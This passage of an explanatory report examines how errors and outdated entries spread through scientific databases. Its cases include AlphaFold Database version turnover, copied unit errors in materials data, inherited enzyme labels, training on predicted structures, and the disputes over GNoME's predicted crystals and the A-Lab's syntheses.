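The AFDB's managers dealt with outdated models in version 6, which they matched to the UniProt release of June 2025. The files came out in September 2025, and EMBL-EBI dates the public announcement to 7 October. Until then, UniProt, the modelling service SWISS-MODEL and eventually the AFDB displayed warnings on the outdated models.

The total rose by 26 million, but this figure hides a much larger turnover. EMBL-EBI gives the following counts:

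| Change from version 4 to version 6 | Entries |
|---|---|
| Added | 65,711,653 |
| Removed | 39,324,993 |
| Sequence changed | 276,539 |
| Sequence unchanged | 175,082,297 |

In version 6, 73% of entries have updated descriptions and a new version number but keep their version 4 coordinates. Only 0.13% of all version 4 entries had a changed sequence, compared with about 2.5% of the human entries in Tsitsa and colleagues' survey. The database-wide average would therefore have made outdated entries seem a trivial problem to someone working on human proteins.

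A user might reasonably assume that a version 6 file contains a newer prediction than a version 4 file. For most proteins it does not. The number identifies a release of the whole database, and what it implies about a particular structure depends on the entry:

| File | What the user can infer |
|---|---|
| Version 3 | The structure may contain the 2022 fault, and only the public list can settle it |
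| Version 4 | The 2022 fault is gone, but the sequence dates from 2021 |
| Version 6, unchanged entry | The structure is the one from version 4, and its sequence still matched UniProt in June 2025 |
| Version 6, added or changed entry | The structure is a new prediction |

EMBL-EBI publishes a separate file that assigns each entry to one of the four categories of change. A user who has only the structure file would need to look up the entry there. If every structure file recorded the prediction date and a fingerprint of the sequence, users could determine the category without a second download.

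Version numbers have caused confusion before. In July 2022 the developers of the molecular viewer ChimeraX (2022) noticed that the version numbers in the AFDB's file names did not match its release numbers, which users were more likely to see. They planned to document the difference and advise EMBL-EBI to make the two match.

The AFDB continued to go out of date after version 6. UniProt (2025) had already announced that from early 2026 it would largely restrict itself to reference proteomes, a selection of genomes that represents the diversity of species. The first release under this rule has 203,130,941 entries (UniProt, 2026), almost 38 million fewer than version 6 of the AFDB. Isoforms, alternative forms of a protein from the same gene, account for only 40,054 of the difference, so millions of AFDB models belong to sequences that UniProt has dropped. UniProt made the selection to improve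 its coverage of species, not to remove wrong sequences, so many of these models may still be accurate. But UniProt will no longer correct their descriptions. In autumn 2026 the AlphaFold Database home page carried a promise of further updates but no schedule.

### When software fails visibly and when it does not

ChimeraX's public bug tracker shows how corrections reach one widely used program. Tom Goddard, one of its developers, saw the October 2022 notice on a mailing list and opened a ticket before the repaired files came out. To switch to version 4, he had to change one number and, because the AFDB had deleted some entries, rebuild the index that ChimeraX uses to search by sequence. The rebuild required a 92-gigabyte download, which he expected to take three days. He had to rebuild the index again because the first attempt garbled the titles. He then changed a settings file on the team's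 server so that installed copies of ChimeraX would also switch.

The change to version 6 went less smoothly. Dahlström reports in *Sequence search found 1 AlphaFold id that do not have AlphaFold database* that in October 2025 a biochemist in Finland could not open a model and asked whether she was doing something wrong. While answering her, Goddard saw that version 6 had come out the month before. ChimeraX had still been requesting version 4, which caused no visible problem as long as the old file existed.

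In early 2026 two more requests failed because the AFDB had deleted the version 4 files of the proteins in question. Bauer reported one failure in *alphafold match not finding model*. Goddard reported the other in *Alphafold database fetch fails for P29474* and explained the cause. He had set ChimeraX to use version 6 some weeks earlier, but an extra entry in the settings file kept the change from taking effect in ChimeraX 1.11 and earlier. The deletion exposed this mistake; otherwise, the program would have gone on supplying old models. That would have been harmless for most proteins, because the coordinates were the same, but for a protein with a revised sequence the user would have received an obsolete structure without any message.

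The AFDB's managers have also caused a visible failure on purpose. In July 2022 they changed the layout of the files that hold the PAE scores, and programs written for the old layout could have misread the new one. Sameer Velankar of EMBL-EBI, in a message forwarded by Gerard (2022), explained that they had renamed a field so that "existing code breaks rather than potentially silently returning wrong values". Croll, in *Make alphafold fetch and pae commands work with version 3*, complained of "surprise changes", but he supplied a fix for ChimeraX the day after the release. An earlier warning would have avoided the surprise and still kept the failure visible.

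None of this reaches private copies of the database. A laboratory that downloaded the files in August 2022 can go on using them for years, because its programs never send the AFDB a request that could fail. Outdated instructions can also keep an old version in use. *alphafold-database skill*, a guide by microck that tells AI agents how to use the AFDB, still specified version 4 file names and the version 4 bulk collection in May 2026. An agent following it would get an error if it requested a deleted file from the website, but a bulk download of version 4 would appear to work normally.

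### How many users replaced their files

No study appears to have measured how many users replaced the faulty files of 2022, but there is some evidence about software and other databases. ChimeraX switched to version 4 in its next release. Conev and colleagues report that two resources built on AFDB models, AlphaFill and AlphaMissense, were still using outdated models at the end of 2025. AlphaSync still listed version 4 as its source in March 2026, though this matters less because it recomputes the structures whose sequences have changed.

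Bertoni and colleagues count more than 18,000 downloads of proteome archives, each containing the structures for one organism. This count indicates how many copies may exist, but not whether anyone has updated them. The archives available before July 2022 did not contain the miscompiled structures, so the main risk for people who kept them is that their copies become outdated.

EMBL-EBI could estimate uptake of the corrected files from its server logs by counting how many of the IP addresses that downloaded an affected version 3 file later downloaded the version 4 file. The estimate would be rough because people change computers and institutions share addresses. It would also miss anyone who got the structures from a colleague or another database, and these users are probably the least likely to have seen the notice.

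## How errors spread through copies, annotations and training data

Copying a wrong entry into a second database makes it harder to correct. It also makes the entry look better supported, because it now appears in two databases. The error can also spread when software assigns the entry's label to similar proteins, or when developers train a new model on the entry.

### Copied values and false agreement

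Many materials science databases consist of values that people or AI systems have collected from published papers. In *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) traced a hundredfold error in data on solid electrolytes, materials that carry ions through a battery without a liquid. The source article gave conductivity in siemens per metre, but the number was entered in a later database as siemens per centimetre, a unit 100 times larger. A machine-learning study used that database. The wrong value did not stand out because the conductivities of solid electrolytes span several orders of magnitude.

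A reader who has the original paper can sometimes catch such a mistake by comparing the text with a graph, but someone who sees only the finished database can't make that comparison. In another case, the text gave a conductivity σ of 8.54 × 10⁻³ S/cm at 25 °C, and the graph plotted ln(σT), where T is the temperature in kelvin. With σ in S/cm, the point should lie at 0.93, but it lay at 5.54, which is the correct value for σ in S/m.

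Wang and colleagues do not estimate how often errors spread between databases, and the hundredfold error is a single traced case. But ambiguous sources are fairly common. Of 83 papers on gel electrolytes, nine gave a value in the text that did not match their graph, and three had unclear axes. The conductivity read from one plotted point ranged from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ S/cm, depending on which quantity the reader took the axis to show.

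The usual defence against a wrong value is to compare several reports, which works only if the reports are independent. Suppose a material has two candidate conductivities, one 100 times the other, and both seem equally likely at first. An independent report gives the right one 90% of the time, the wrong one 5% of the time and some other number in the remaining cases. Each report of a value then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.90/0.05 = 18, so after k independent reports that agree:

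odds that the value is right = 18^k

A copy agrees with the original whether the original is right or wrong, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

| Reports that agree | Odds of being right | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | 18 to 1 | 5.3% |
| Three independent | 5,832 to 1 | 0.02% |
| One and two copies of it | 18 to 1 | 5.3% |

The copied value is about 300 times as likely to be wrong as the independently confirmed one, but a user who sees three matching numbers cannot tell whether they were copied or independently confirmed.

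Copies also make an average look too precise. If the errors in n reports have a correlation of ρ, the reports are worth only this many independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Averaging three independent measurements, each with a scatter of 10%, gives an error of about 5.8%. If the three values are copies of one measurement, their errors are perfectly correlated, so they count as one measurement and the error stays at 10%. If laboratories never copied each other but misread the same unit convention, their errors are partly correlated, and the error of their average is between 5.8% and 10%.

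Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, describe how copying defeats automatic checks. Their group uses a language model to build a database of electro-optic crystals, which change how they bend light when someone applies a voltage. One of their checks compares the logarithm y of each reported value with the median of all reports:

score = 0.6745 × (y − median) / max(MAD, δ₀)

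MAD is the median distance of the reports from their median, and δ₀ is a minimum that allows for normal differences between laboratories. The program flags any value whose score is above 3.5 or below −3.5. This works well for isolated errors, because one or two extreme values barely move a median.

Suppose two laboratories measure conductivities of 1.0 and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ S/cm, while three databases hold copies of a wrong value, 10⁻² S/cm. The median is the wrong value, and the MAD is zero because most of the reports are identical. With δ₀ set at 0.05, both correct measurements score about −27 and the program flags them as errors. It may also propose multiplying them by 100, because it treats a value that lies a whole number of powers of ten from the median as a probable unit error. For this reason, Manoj and colleagues store every correction as a hypothesis and never overwrite the original number.

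Papers often cite a known constant for comparison, and these quoted values are a common source of such copies. In one run, the group's program extracted 816 candidate values from 43 papers, and its checks marked 86 of them as cited or comparison values rather than the papers' own results. A program without these checks would have counted each one as a new measurement.

Checking data against a law of physics can expose an error that a majority vote would confirm. For one crystal, an equation links three of the constants the program extracted. Calculating the third from the other two gave 103 picometres per volt, but the extracted value was 10.73, which suggested a tenfold unit error. Fewer such checks exist for protein structures. For example, the register error that spread among the coronavirus polymerase structures broke no law of physics.

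### Labels passed from one protein to another

Most proteins in public databases have a label for their function, such as the reaction an enzyme catalyses, but few of these labels come from experiments on the protein itself. Software usually finds a similar sequence that already has a label and copies it to the new protein. If the original label is wrong, or if the two proteins do different jobs, the new label will be wrong. It can then be copied to other proteins in the same way.

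In the classic study *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009), Schnoes, Brown and colleagues checked 7,255 sequences labelled as members of 37 enzyme families that experimenters had studied closely. They counted a label as correct only if the sequence resembled that family closely enough and contained the residues that the reaction needs. In the three databases that relied mostly on automatic labels, the average error rate ranged from 5% to 63% across the six larger groups the families belong to. In the human-curated Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to zero for most families.

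The three automatic databases often agreed. In one group of enzymes, their error rates were similar (24%, 22% and 22%), largely because they held many of the same sequences with the same labels. Someone who looked up an enzyme in all three would often have found the same error in each.

One bacterial protein had the label "mandelate racemase", although it matched a different family, the fuconate dehydratases, and had all the residues for that family's reaction. Eleven very similar sequences had the same doubtful label. Schnoes and colleagues infer that the error spread from one sequence to others, but they could not trace its path because the records did not include the source of each label. This explanation fits the overall trend, in which almost none of the sequences deposited in 1993 had a wrong label but about 40% of those deposited in 2005 did.

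These rates do not apply to all proteins, because the study covered groups in which similar enzymes catalyse different reactions, which makes transferring a label unusually risky. In 85% of the errors, the label was more specific than the evidence supported, often because the protein belonged to the broad group but not to the family named.

In a later study, *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) chose 122 proteins from one class in the BRENDA enzyme database and set out to test their labels in the laboratory. Enzymes in this class use oxygen to oxidise small acids such as lactate. Only 65 of the proteins dissolved well enough to test. Of these, 24 contained the domain typical of the class, and 14 of those 24 worked as expected. The other 41 lacked the domain, and none of them showed the class's typical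 broad activity. Some inactive proteins may have folded badly in the test, but further experiments confirmed four other functions among the mislabelled sequences.

Proteins without the typical domain rose from 78% of the class in 2017 to 87% in 2019. The database had grown almost entirely by adding relatives of proteins that were probably already mislabelled. One such cluster, in which the laboratory tests had found a different enzyme, grew from 24 sequences to 220. Rembeza and Engqvist suspect that some of the errors go back to early papers that described an enzyme incorrectly. Across all of BRENDA, about 18% of sequences had little similarity to any tested enzyme of their class, so their labels are doubtful but not necessarily wrong.

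The newest measurement comes from BioCyc, a collection of databases on the genes and metabolism of microbes and other organisms. Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues compared protein labels in ten bacterial genomes before and after curators reviewed the literature (*Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, 2026). The curators changed the stated function of 13% of proteins on average, with a range from 5.3% to 22.7%. These changes include naming proteins whose function had been unknown and making vague labels more precise, so the percentage is not an error rate. It also leaves out wrong labels for proteins that nobody has studied, since the curators relied mainly on published experiments.

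Caspi and colleagues also describe a case in which a majority vote among databases would have given the wrong answer. Almost all databases listed a group of enzymes as ureidoglycolate hydrolases, which release ammonia. The enzymes are lyases, which release urea. Only MetaCyc, a curated part of BioCyc, had the right function.

Some specialists doubt that such errors do much damage. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025) points out that biologists have made many discoveries with imperfect databases, perhaps because errors cancel out, large amounts of good data outweigh them, or follow-up experiments catch them. Good data could plausibly outweigh errors in large surveys, and experiments could plausibly catch them in well-studied proteins. Inherited labels are less likely to have errors that cancel out, because a whole family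 then has the same mistake. Follow-up experiments also cover only a small share of proteins. Of the 214,000 UniProt proteins with a unique enzyme number in 2017, about 7,000 had been assigned it from experimental evidence. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* cites estimates ranging from less than 0.5% to 15% for the share of all UniProt proteins linked to experimental data.

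AI has increased the supply of labels. In 2022, UniProt gained more than 40 million annotations from a Google Research language model, according to EMBL's *PDBe-SIFTS for protein sequence-structure mapping* (2026). Language models can make mistakes that are hard to spot. In *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), one model's most common error was a fluent, consistent description of the wrong protein family.

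### The AlphaFold Database's new residue annotations

In October 2026 the AlphaFold Database began showing AI-derived notes on individual residues. A user who clicks on a residue in a predicted structure can find papers that describe what it does, what it touches or what happens when it mutates.

A language model trained to recognise technical terms first searches structural biology papers for mentions of residues and mutations. Software then matches each mention to a position in the protein's UniProt sequence using SIFTS, a resource that maps residues in PDB structures to UniProt positions. *Text Annotations (AI)*, on the website of the PDB's European branch (PDBe), says each of these notes comes with quality indicators from the structure's validation files.

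The main safeguard is that AlphaFold models receive notes only from experimentally determined PDB structures. Each note is therefore backed by a paper and an experiment, and should not pass from one prediction to the next as enzyme labels do. SIFTS also helps match residue numbers, since a paper may number residues differently from UniProt.

This safeguard does not prevent the language model from attaching a statement about one residue to another in the same sentence, or to a related protein that the paper mentions for comparison. Manoj and colleagues found such errors in their own database, where 11 of the 112 accepted values they compared with a trusted reference were the right number under the wrong label. A correct note can also mislead if AlphaFold has put the residue in the wrong place. For example, a residue might be correctly labelled as binding a drug while AlphaFold's model shows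 it pointing away from the pocket. Users can check for the first kind of mistake by following the link to the paper, but to check for the second they must also open the experimental structure.

### What a model learns from AlphaFold's structures

A model trained on predictions can pick up faults too small to see in any single entry. The best evidence comes from inverse folding, the reverse of structure prediction. An inverse-folding program takes the shape of a protein backbone and proposes a sequence that should fold into it, which is useful for designing proteins. Researchers usually measure its success by sequence recovery, the share of positions at which it proposes the same amino acid as the natural protein.

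Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, collected 19,392 proteins that had both a PDB structure and an AFDB model with a mean pLDDT above 70. The two versions of each protein differed by about 0.2 Å on average, less than two crystal forms of one protein typically differ. This may be because AlphaFold had trained on many of these PDB structures. The team trained several inverse-folding programs twice, once on the PDB structures and once on the AFDB models, and tested them on experimental structures.

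PiFold, the best program in the first test, had a recovery of 43.76% after training on PDB structures and 17.16% after training on AFDB models. A second test, on 1,575 other experimental structures, gave similar results. The last column shows the effect of a repair the team developed.

| Program | Trained on PDB | Trained on AFDB | Trained on repaired AFDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructGNN | 32.6% | 26.0% | 30.0% |
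| GraphTrans | 32.8% | 27.1% | 30.6% |
| GVP | 34.8% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| ProteinMPNN | 42.3% | 26.5% | 35.2% |
| PiFold | 43.7% | 17.7% | 35.4% |

The programs that did best with PDB data generally lost the most. Tan and colleagues attribute this to AlphaFold's over-regular geometry, which stronger programs learn more thoroughly. Backbone angles in AFDB models cluster more tightly around the favoured values than those in PDB structures, and bond lengths vary less. For one backbone bond, the variance in the PDB was nearly four times that in the AFDB. Some of the PDB's extra variation is real and some is experimental error, so a bond length in an AFDB model is not necessarily less accurate. The harm comes from using a program on data whose pattern differs from that of its training data.

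AlphaFold uses the sequence to place the atoms, so its backbones may also contain tiny regularities that reveal which amino acid belongs at each position. A program could learn to use these regularities and then fail on experimental structures, which lack them. PiFold's results fit this explanation. On AFDB versions of the test proteins, the AFDB-trained PiFold recovered 62.87% of the sequence, compared with 44.31% for the PDB-trained one. ProteinMPNN's results do not fit it, because the AFDB-trained version did worse even on AFDB structures (30.48% against 41.87%).

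A developer who both trained and tested PiFold on the AFDB would therefore have chosen the version that fails on real proteins. Auditing individual entries would not have revealed the problem, because nearly every structure was almost identical to its experimental counterpart. The team found the bias only when it tested the trained programs on experimental data.

The team proposed repairing the AFDB models with a small neural network called DeSAE. To train it, they took PDB structures, chose 10% of the residues at random and moved one backbone atom in each to the midpoint of the other three. The network learned to restore the original positions, and so learned the local geometry of experimental structures. The team then passed the AFDB models through it. The overall shapes barely changed, but PiFold's recovery after training on the repaired models was 35.4%, which closes about two-thirds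 of the gap. For the other programs, the repair closed between 55% and 65% of the gap.

DeSAE adjusts only the backbone, so any bias in the side chains remains. It also makes local geometry look more like the PDB's without testing whether the fold is right, so it probably wouldn't correct a misplaced domain.

The experiment tested training on predictions alone, which is the harshest case. Predicted structures can still be useful for inverse folding. Tan and colleagues list ESM-IF, a program trained on millions of predicted structures, among the strong performers.

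### Distillation and model collapse

AlphaFold's developers deliberately train models on predicted structures, a practice called distillation. They trained AlphaFold 2 partly on its own most confident predictions, and reportedly trained AlphaFold 3 partly on AlphaFold 2's, mixed with experimental structures. Training AlphaFold 3 on AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions as well reduced false structure in disordered regions, so distillation can remove an error that the older model, or teacher, does not make. But if the teacher confidently predicts a fold for a region that is really disordered, the new model may learn that error too.

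Selecting predictions by confidence removes many errors but keeps the silent ones. Suppose a teacher makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong. The developers discard every prediction with a low score, which removes 80 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones:

share wrong after selection = 20 / (20 + 810) = 2.4%

The training set is much cleaner than before, when 10% of it was wrong, but all 20 remaining errors have high scores. If they come from one class of protein, the new model will be trained on consistent examples of the same mistake. Its agreement with the teacher model on that class would then be no more informative than a copied report.

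Experiments with text and image models have shown that training models on their own output over many generations can make their results worse and more uniform, a problem known as model collapse. Pop and colleagues note that nobody has established how far this happens in computational biology. PiFold's performance dropped after a single round of training, so it is not an example of model collapse.

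A calculation shows why the results become more uniform and why adding real data helps. Suppose a model learns the average and variance of some quantity from 100 examples, generates 100 new examples, and passes them to the next model. The variance calculated around the sample's own average is too small by 1% on average. After 100 generations, the expected variance is therefore 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the original. If 10 of the 100 examples in each generation are fresh measurements instead, the expected variance levels off at about 95% of the original.

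These figures apply only to this toy model and don't show how much experimental data a protein model needs. The new measurements also have to cover the whole range of cases. New PDB structures could help keep the geometry of well-studied proteins realistic, but they would help less with proteins that experimenters have never managed to study.

### Storing the evidence behind a value

If a database keeps only one value per entry, users cannot tell whether the evidence for that value comes from independent sources. Manoj and colleagues recommend storing every individual report, its source and any quality flags, along with the consensus value and a measure of how well the reports agree. Ten papers that quote one measurement should count as one source. The database should also keep rejected values and the reasons they were rejected, so that someone can reverse a bad decision.

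One measure of agreement is the Birge ratio, which compares the differences between n reports with their stated uncertainties:

R = √{ Σ [(v_i − v̄)² / σ_i²] / (n − 1) }

Here v_i is a reported value, σ_i is its uncertainty and v̄ is the weighted average. A ratio near 1 means the reports differ about as much as expected. A much larger ratio suggests an error, or measurements made under different conditions. Three exact copies give a ratio of zero, which is also suspicious because independent measurements rarely agree to the last digit.

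For conductivities, Wang and colleagues would record the published number, what it physically meant, and how the curator converted it. From this record, a later user could have seen that someone had read siemens per metre as siemens per centimetre, and corrected the mistake without searching for the article.

For protein labels, Schnoes and colleagues recommend evidence codes, standard tags that distinguish experimental results from computer inferences. They also advise curators to name only a protein's broad group when the evidence does not identify its family. This would prevent many errors, but far fewer proteins would have a specific label.

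An "inferred by computer" tag does not show which other entries the inference relied on. Pop and colleagues argue that databases should also record this. If the eleven doubtful mandelate racemases had each been linked to the entry that supplied its label, a curator who corrected that entry could have found them all at once. Without such links, corrections spread slowly, if at all. *Interactive tools for functional annotation of bacterial genomes* found that even new experimental results can take years to reach curated databases.

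Provenance records depend on the people who submit the data. Pop and colleagues know of no tool that can recognise computer-generated data without a label, and many users ignore the labels that exist. Errors are harder to trace through neural networks. A transferred enzyme label may have a single source, whereas an AlphaFold prediction depends on the sequences in its alignment and on everything the network learned in training. A database can record the alignment and the network version, but working out which training structures caused a particular mistake is an open research problem. Correcting a PDB entry therefore does not reveal which predictions the error affected.

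## AI-produced data in materials science and enzyme research

AlphaFold's developers had unusually good ways to check their predictions, including a large archive of measured structures and a contest with unpublished answers. Developers in other sciences also release AI predictions in bulk, often with weaker checks. Two disputes, one about new crystals and one about the functions of bacterial proteins, help show which safeguards matter.

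### How GNoME predicted 381,000 stable crystals

An inorganic crystal, such as table salt or the oxide in a battery electrode, is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction. Chemists can draw far more arrangements than can exist, because most would turn into a mixture of other compounds. To predict whether a candidate is stable, they calculate its energy and subtract the energy of the most stable mixture with the same overall composition:

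decomposition energy = E(candidate) − Σ wᵢ E(competitor i)

The energies are per atom, and wᵢ is the share of atoms that would end up in competitor i. A negative result means the candidate should not decompose. A compound lies on the convex hull if no mixture of other compounds has a lower energy.

The energies usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. The Materials Project, a public database at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has DFT structures for roughly 200,000 crystals, according to Nature, but surveying millions at a time with DFT would take too much computing time.

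Google DeepMind built GNoME, a set of neural networks that predict a crystal's energy with far less computation than density functional theory (DFT). *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes six rounds of training. In each round, software generated candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and the networks filtered out those they predicted to be unstable. The energies of the rest were then calculated with DFT and became training data for the next round. The share of selected structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

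The project found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the compounds in earlier databases. When the new structures are also compared with one another, only 381,000 of them lie on the hull. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced both figures to the public, rounding the second to 380,000.

GNoME started from database snapshots taken in 2021, and 736 of its structures matched crystals that experimenters had made independently. This is good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals, but it does not give an error rate, because the comparison did not count predicted crystals that chemists had tried and failed to make. The 80% figure measures agreement with DFT, so it cannot reveal errors that GNoME shares with DFT.

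### Predicted order in disordered crystals

In many real crystals, two similar elements share one set of positions at random. Crystallographers record such a position as, for example, half terbium and half samarium. Standard DFT calculations need a whole atom at every position, so the Materials Project and GNoME describe ordered versions, in which each element has its own positions.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, argue that much of the atomic ordering in GNoME's predicted crystals would not exist in practice. One example is TbSmSeO₂, in which GNoME puts terbium (Tb) and samarium (Sm) on separate sites. The two ions have the same charge and nearly the same radius (0.92 and 0.96 Å), so they would almost certainly mix across those sites. The mixed crystal would have the same structure as the known compound La₂SeO₂.

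A short calculation shows why the omission matters. Random mixing increases a crystal's entropy, which makes the mixed version more stable as the temperature rises. For two elements in equal amounts, the gain per shared site is:

kT ln 2 ≈ 76 meV at 1,000 °C

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, and a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt. In TbSmSeO₂, two of every five atoms are on such sites, so the gain is about 30 meV per atom. The ordered version would need an energy advantage at least that large to be the more stable one at 1,000 °C. GNoME's average error against DFT is only 11 meV per atom, but DFT calculations at absolute zero leave out the entropy.

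Artificial order also lowers a crystal's symmetry, much as painting alternate tiles black leaves fewer ways to shift a tiled floor so that it looks the same. Crystallographers classify crystals by symmetry into 230 space groups. Cheetham and Seshadri compared GNoME's list of 384,870 stable structures with the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main archive of known inorganic crystals. The two most common space groups in the ICSD account for about 16% of its structures but 2.3% of GNoME's. GNoME's four most common groups, which account for about a third of its list, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one group without a centre of symmetry is among the ICSD's 24 most common, and it accounts for 1% of the archive.

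These statistics can expose a systematic error that is hard to see in a single entry. Ordered TbSmSeO₂, for example, has a sensible composition and a favourable energy, so it counts as a silent error if a user takes the ordering as real.

Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random and traced each one's structure to a known crystal in the ICSD, usually one with higher symmetry. This is strong evidence that most entries are variations on known structures, but a sample of ten is too small to rule out tens of thousands of entries with new structures. Even if 26% of the list had structures with no known counterpart, a random sample of ten would include none of them 5% of the time.

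Some of Cheetham and Seshadri's other complaints concern usefulness rather than accuracy. More than 41,000 entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, and a correct prediction for one of these compounds could still be of little use. They acknowledge that GNoME's overall compositions are credible and the underlying approach is sound. Merchant and colleagues had listed the entropy of disorder among the open problems, though only in a clause near the end of the paper.

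In November 2023, Berkeley Lab announced that Google DeepMind was adding 380,000 of the predictions to the Materials Project, a public database. That was nearly twice the number of crystals that Nature reported for the whole database. A few months later, Cheetham and Seshadri found 2,047 entries with full structural details in the Materials Project's GNoME section. The complete list was in Google DeepMind's own online repository.

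### What the A-Lab made

A group led by Gerbrand Ceder at Berkeley published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) on the same day as the GNoME paper. It reports results from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that tries to make predicted compounds. Models trained on published recipes choose the starting powders and the temperature. Robots mix, heat and grind the powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. Other models identify the compounds in the product. If the target makes up less than half of it, an algorithm proposes another recipe.

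The original paper reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days, or 43 with some human help. The result seemed to confirm the predictions experimentally, but it depended on the automatic reading of the X-ray patterns.

A powdered crystal scatters X-rays into a series of peaks, and a mixture produces the peaks of all its components. To identify the components, an analyst proposes a set of structures, calculates their combined pattern and adjusts it to match the measurement. This method is called Rietveld refinement. A good match supports the proposed structures only if other plausible structures match less well.

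Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined all 43 products. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 that the A-Lab counted as full successes:

| Problem | Full successes affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
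| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correct but already reported | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ had both the second and third problems. It formed only after the researchers had reground the A-Lab's product by hand and heated it to a higher temperature. The prediction put magnesium and nickel on separate sites, which should produce an extra peak at about 21.1°. The peak was missing, and the structure file that the A-Lab group supplied showed the two metals mixed. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are known to mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms changes steadily with the composition. The repeating unit is 4.214 Å wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in pure nickel oxide. The reheated sample measured 4.203 Å:

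share of magnesium = (4.203 − 4.172) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 74%

The formula Mg₃NiO₄ implies 75%. The sample therefore had the right composition, but it belonged to a series that chemists had studied for years.

For other targets, the X-ray measurement could not have distinguished the predicted form from the known one. The two forms of one lead-antimony oxide containing tin have almost identical X-ray patterns, so a good fit to one is little evidence against the other. Leeman and colleagues identify the known form as a variant of the pigment Naples yellow. For a copper-magnesium vanadate, the peak that would reveal the order lies at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

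Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made at most three of its 58 targets as predicted, and that none of the three was new. Their fits are limited because they had to recover the data from published plots, and they do not present their alternatives as final. Where two forms give the same pattern, they showed that there was no evidence for the ordered form, but they did not rule it out.

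Ceder replied in December 2023 with more data, which he argued confirmed the syntheses. He had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", Chemistry World reported, but he said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

*Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) appeared more than two years after the original paper. The group had refitted the patterns by hand, and referees had reviewed the new analysis. Szymanski and colleagues removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 57 targets. Of the 40 remaining reported successes, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now ends in "inorganic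 materials".

The two sides still define success differently. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces the target in either an ordered or a partly disordered form, and it acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. A known disordered compound can therefore count as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues count it as a failure to make the predicted crystal. The 36 successes are reasonable evidence that the A-Lab can make compounds with the predicted composition and basic framework, but weak evidence that the ordered structures in the database are right.

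The failed syntheses also revealed that an error in the calculated energy of one well-known compound can make predictions wrong for compounds that compete with it, even if their own energies are accurate. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. DFT puts LaMnO₃ 120 meV per atom above the hull, although chemists have often made it. Because this calculated energy is too high, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ looks stable when it probably isn't.

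### Enzyme functions predicted for *E. coli*

Biologists use four-part Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers to classify the reactions that enzymes catalyse. The first part gives the general type of reaction, and the last usually identifies the exact molecule the enzyme acts on. An error in the last part can mislabel one sugar-processing enzyme as another.

*Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* introduced DeepECtransformer, a neural network that predicts EC numbers from protein sequences. It assigned EC numbers to 464 *Escherichia coli* genes that previously had none. The developers tested three of the proteins in the laboratory, and all three showed the predicted activity.

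In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, Valérie de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked 453 of the predictions one by one, searching the literature and several databases for what biologists already knew about each protein.

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent with existing evidence | 245 (54%) |
| Correct but already in UniProt | 136 (30%) |
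| Correct but less precise than the existing label | 27 (6%) |
| Impossible to confirm or refute | 42 (9%) |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 (1%) |

Many of the model's correct answers were not real predictions. UniProt listed the same EC number as the model for 121 proteins, and 87% of those labels were in the UniProt version used to build the training data.

Several kinds of biological knowledge exposed the errors. The model labelled one protein, YjhQ, as the enzyme that performs the last step in making mycothiol, but *E. coli* doesn't make mycothiol and lacks the other enzymes needed. It assigned another protein, YrhB, a function that the enzyme QueD already performs. Mutants without QueD lose that activity completely, so YrhB cannot be performing it in the cell.

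Published evidence of this kind contradicted 119 predictions. The other 126 errors came from labels the model had repeated across many proteins. For example, it labeled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of bacterial sensor. None of the 12 resembled a known histidine kinase, and experiments had already established a different function for eight of them. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when the model finds no informative pattern in a sequence, it assigns labels that are common in its training data.

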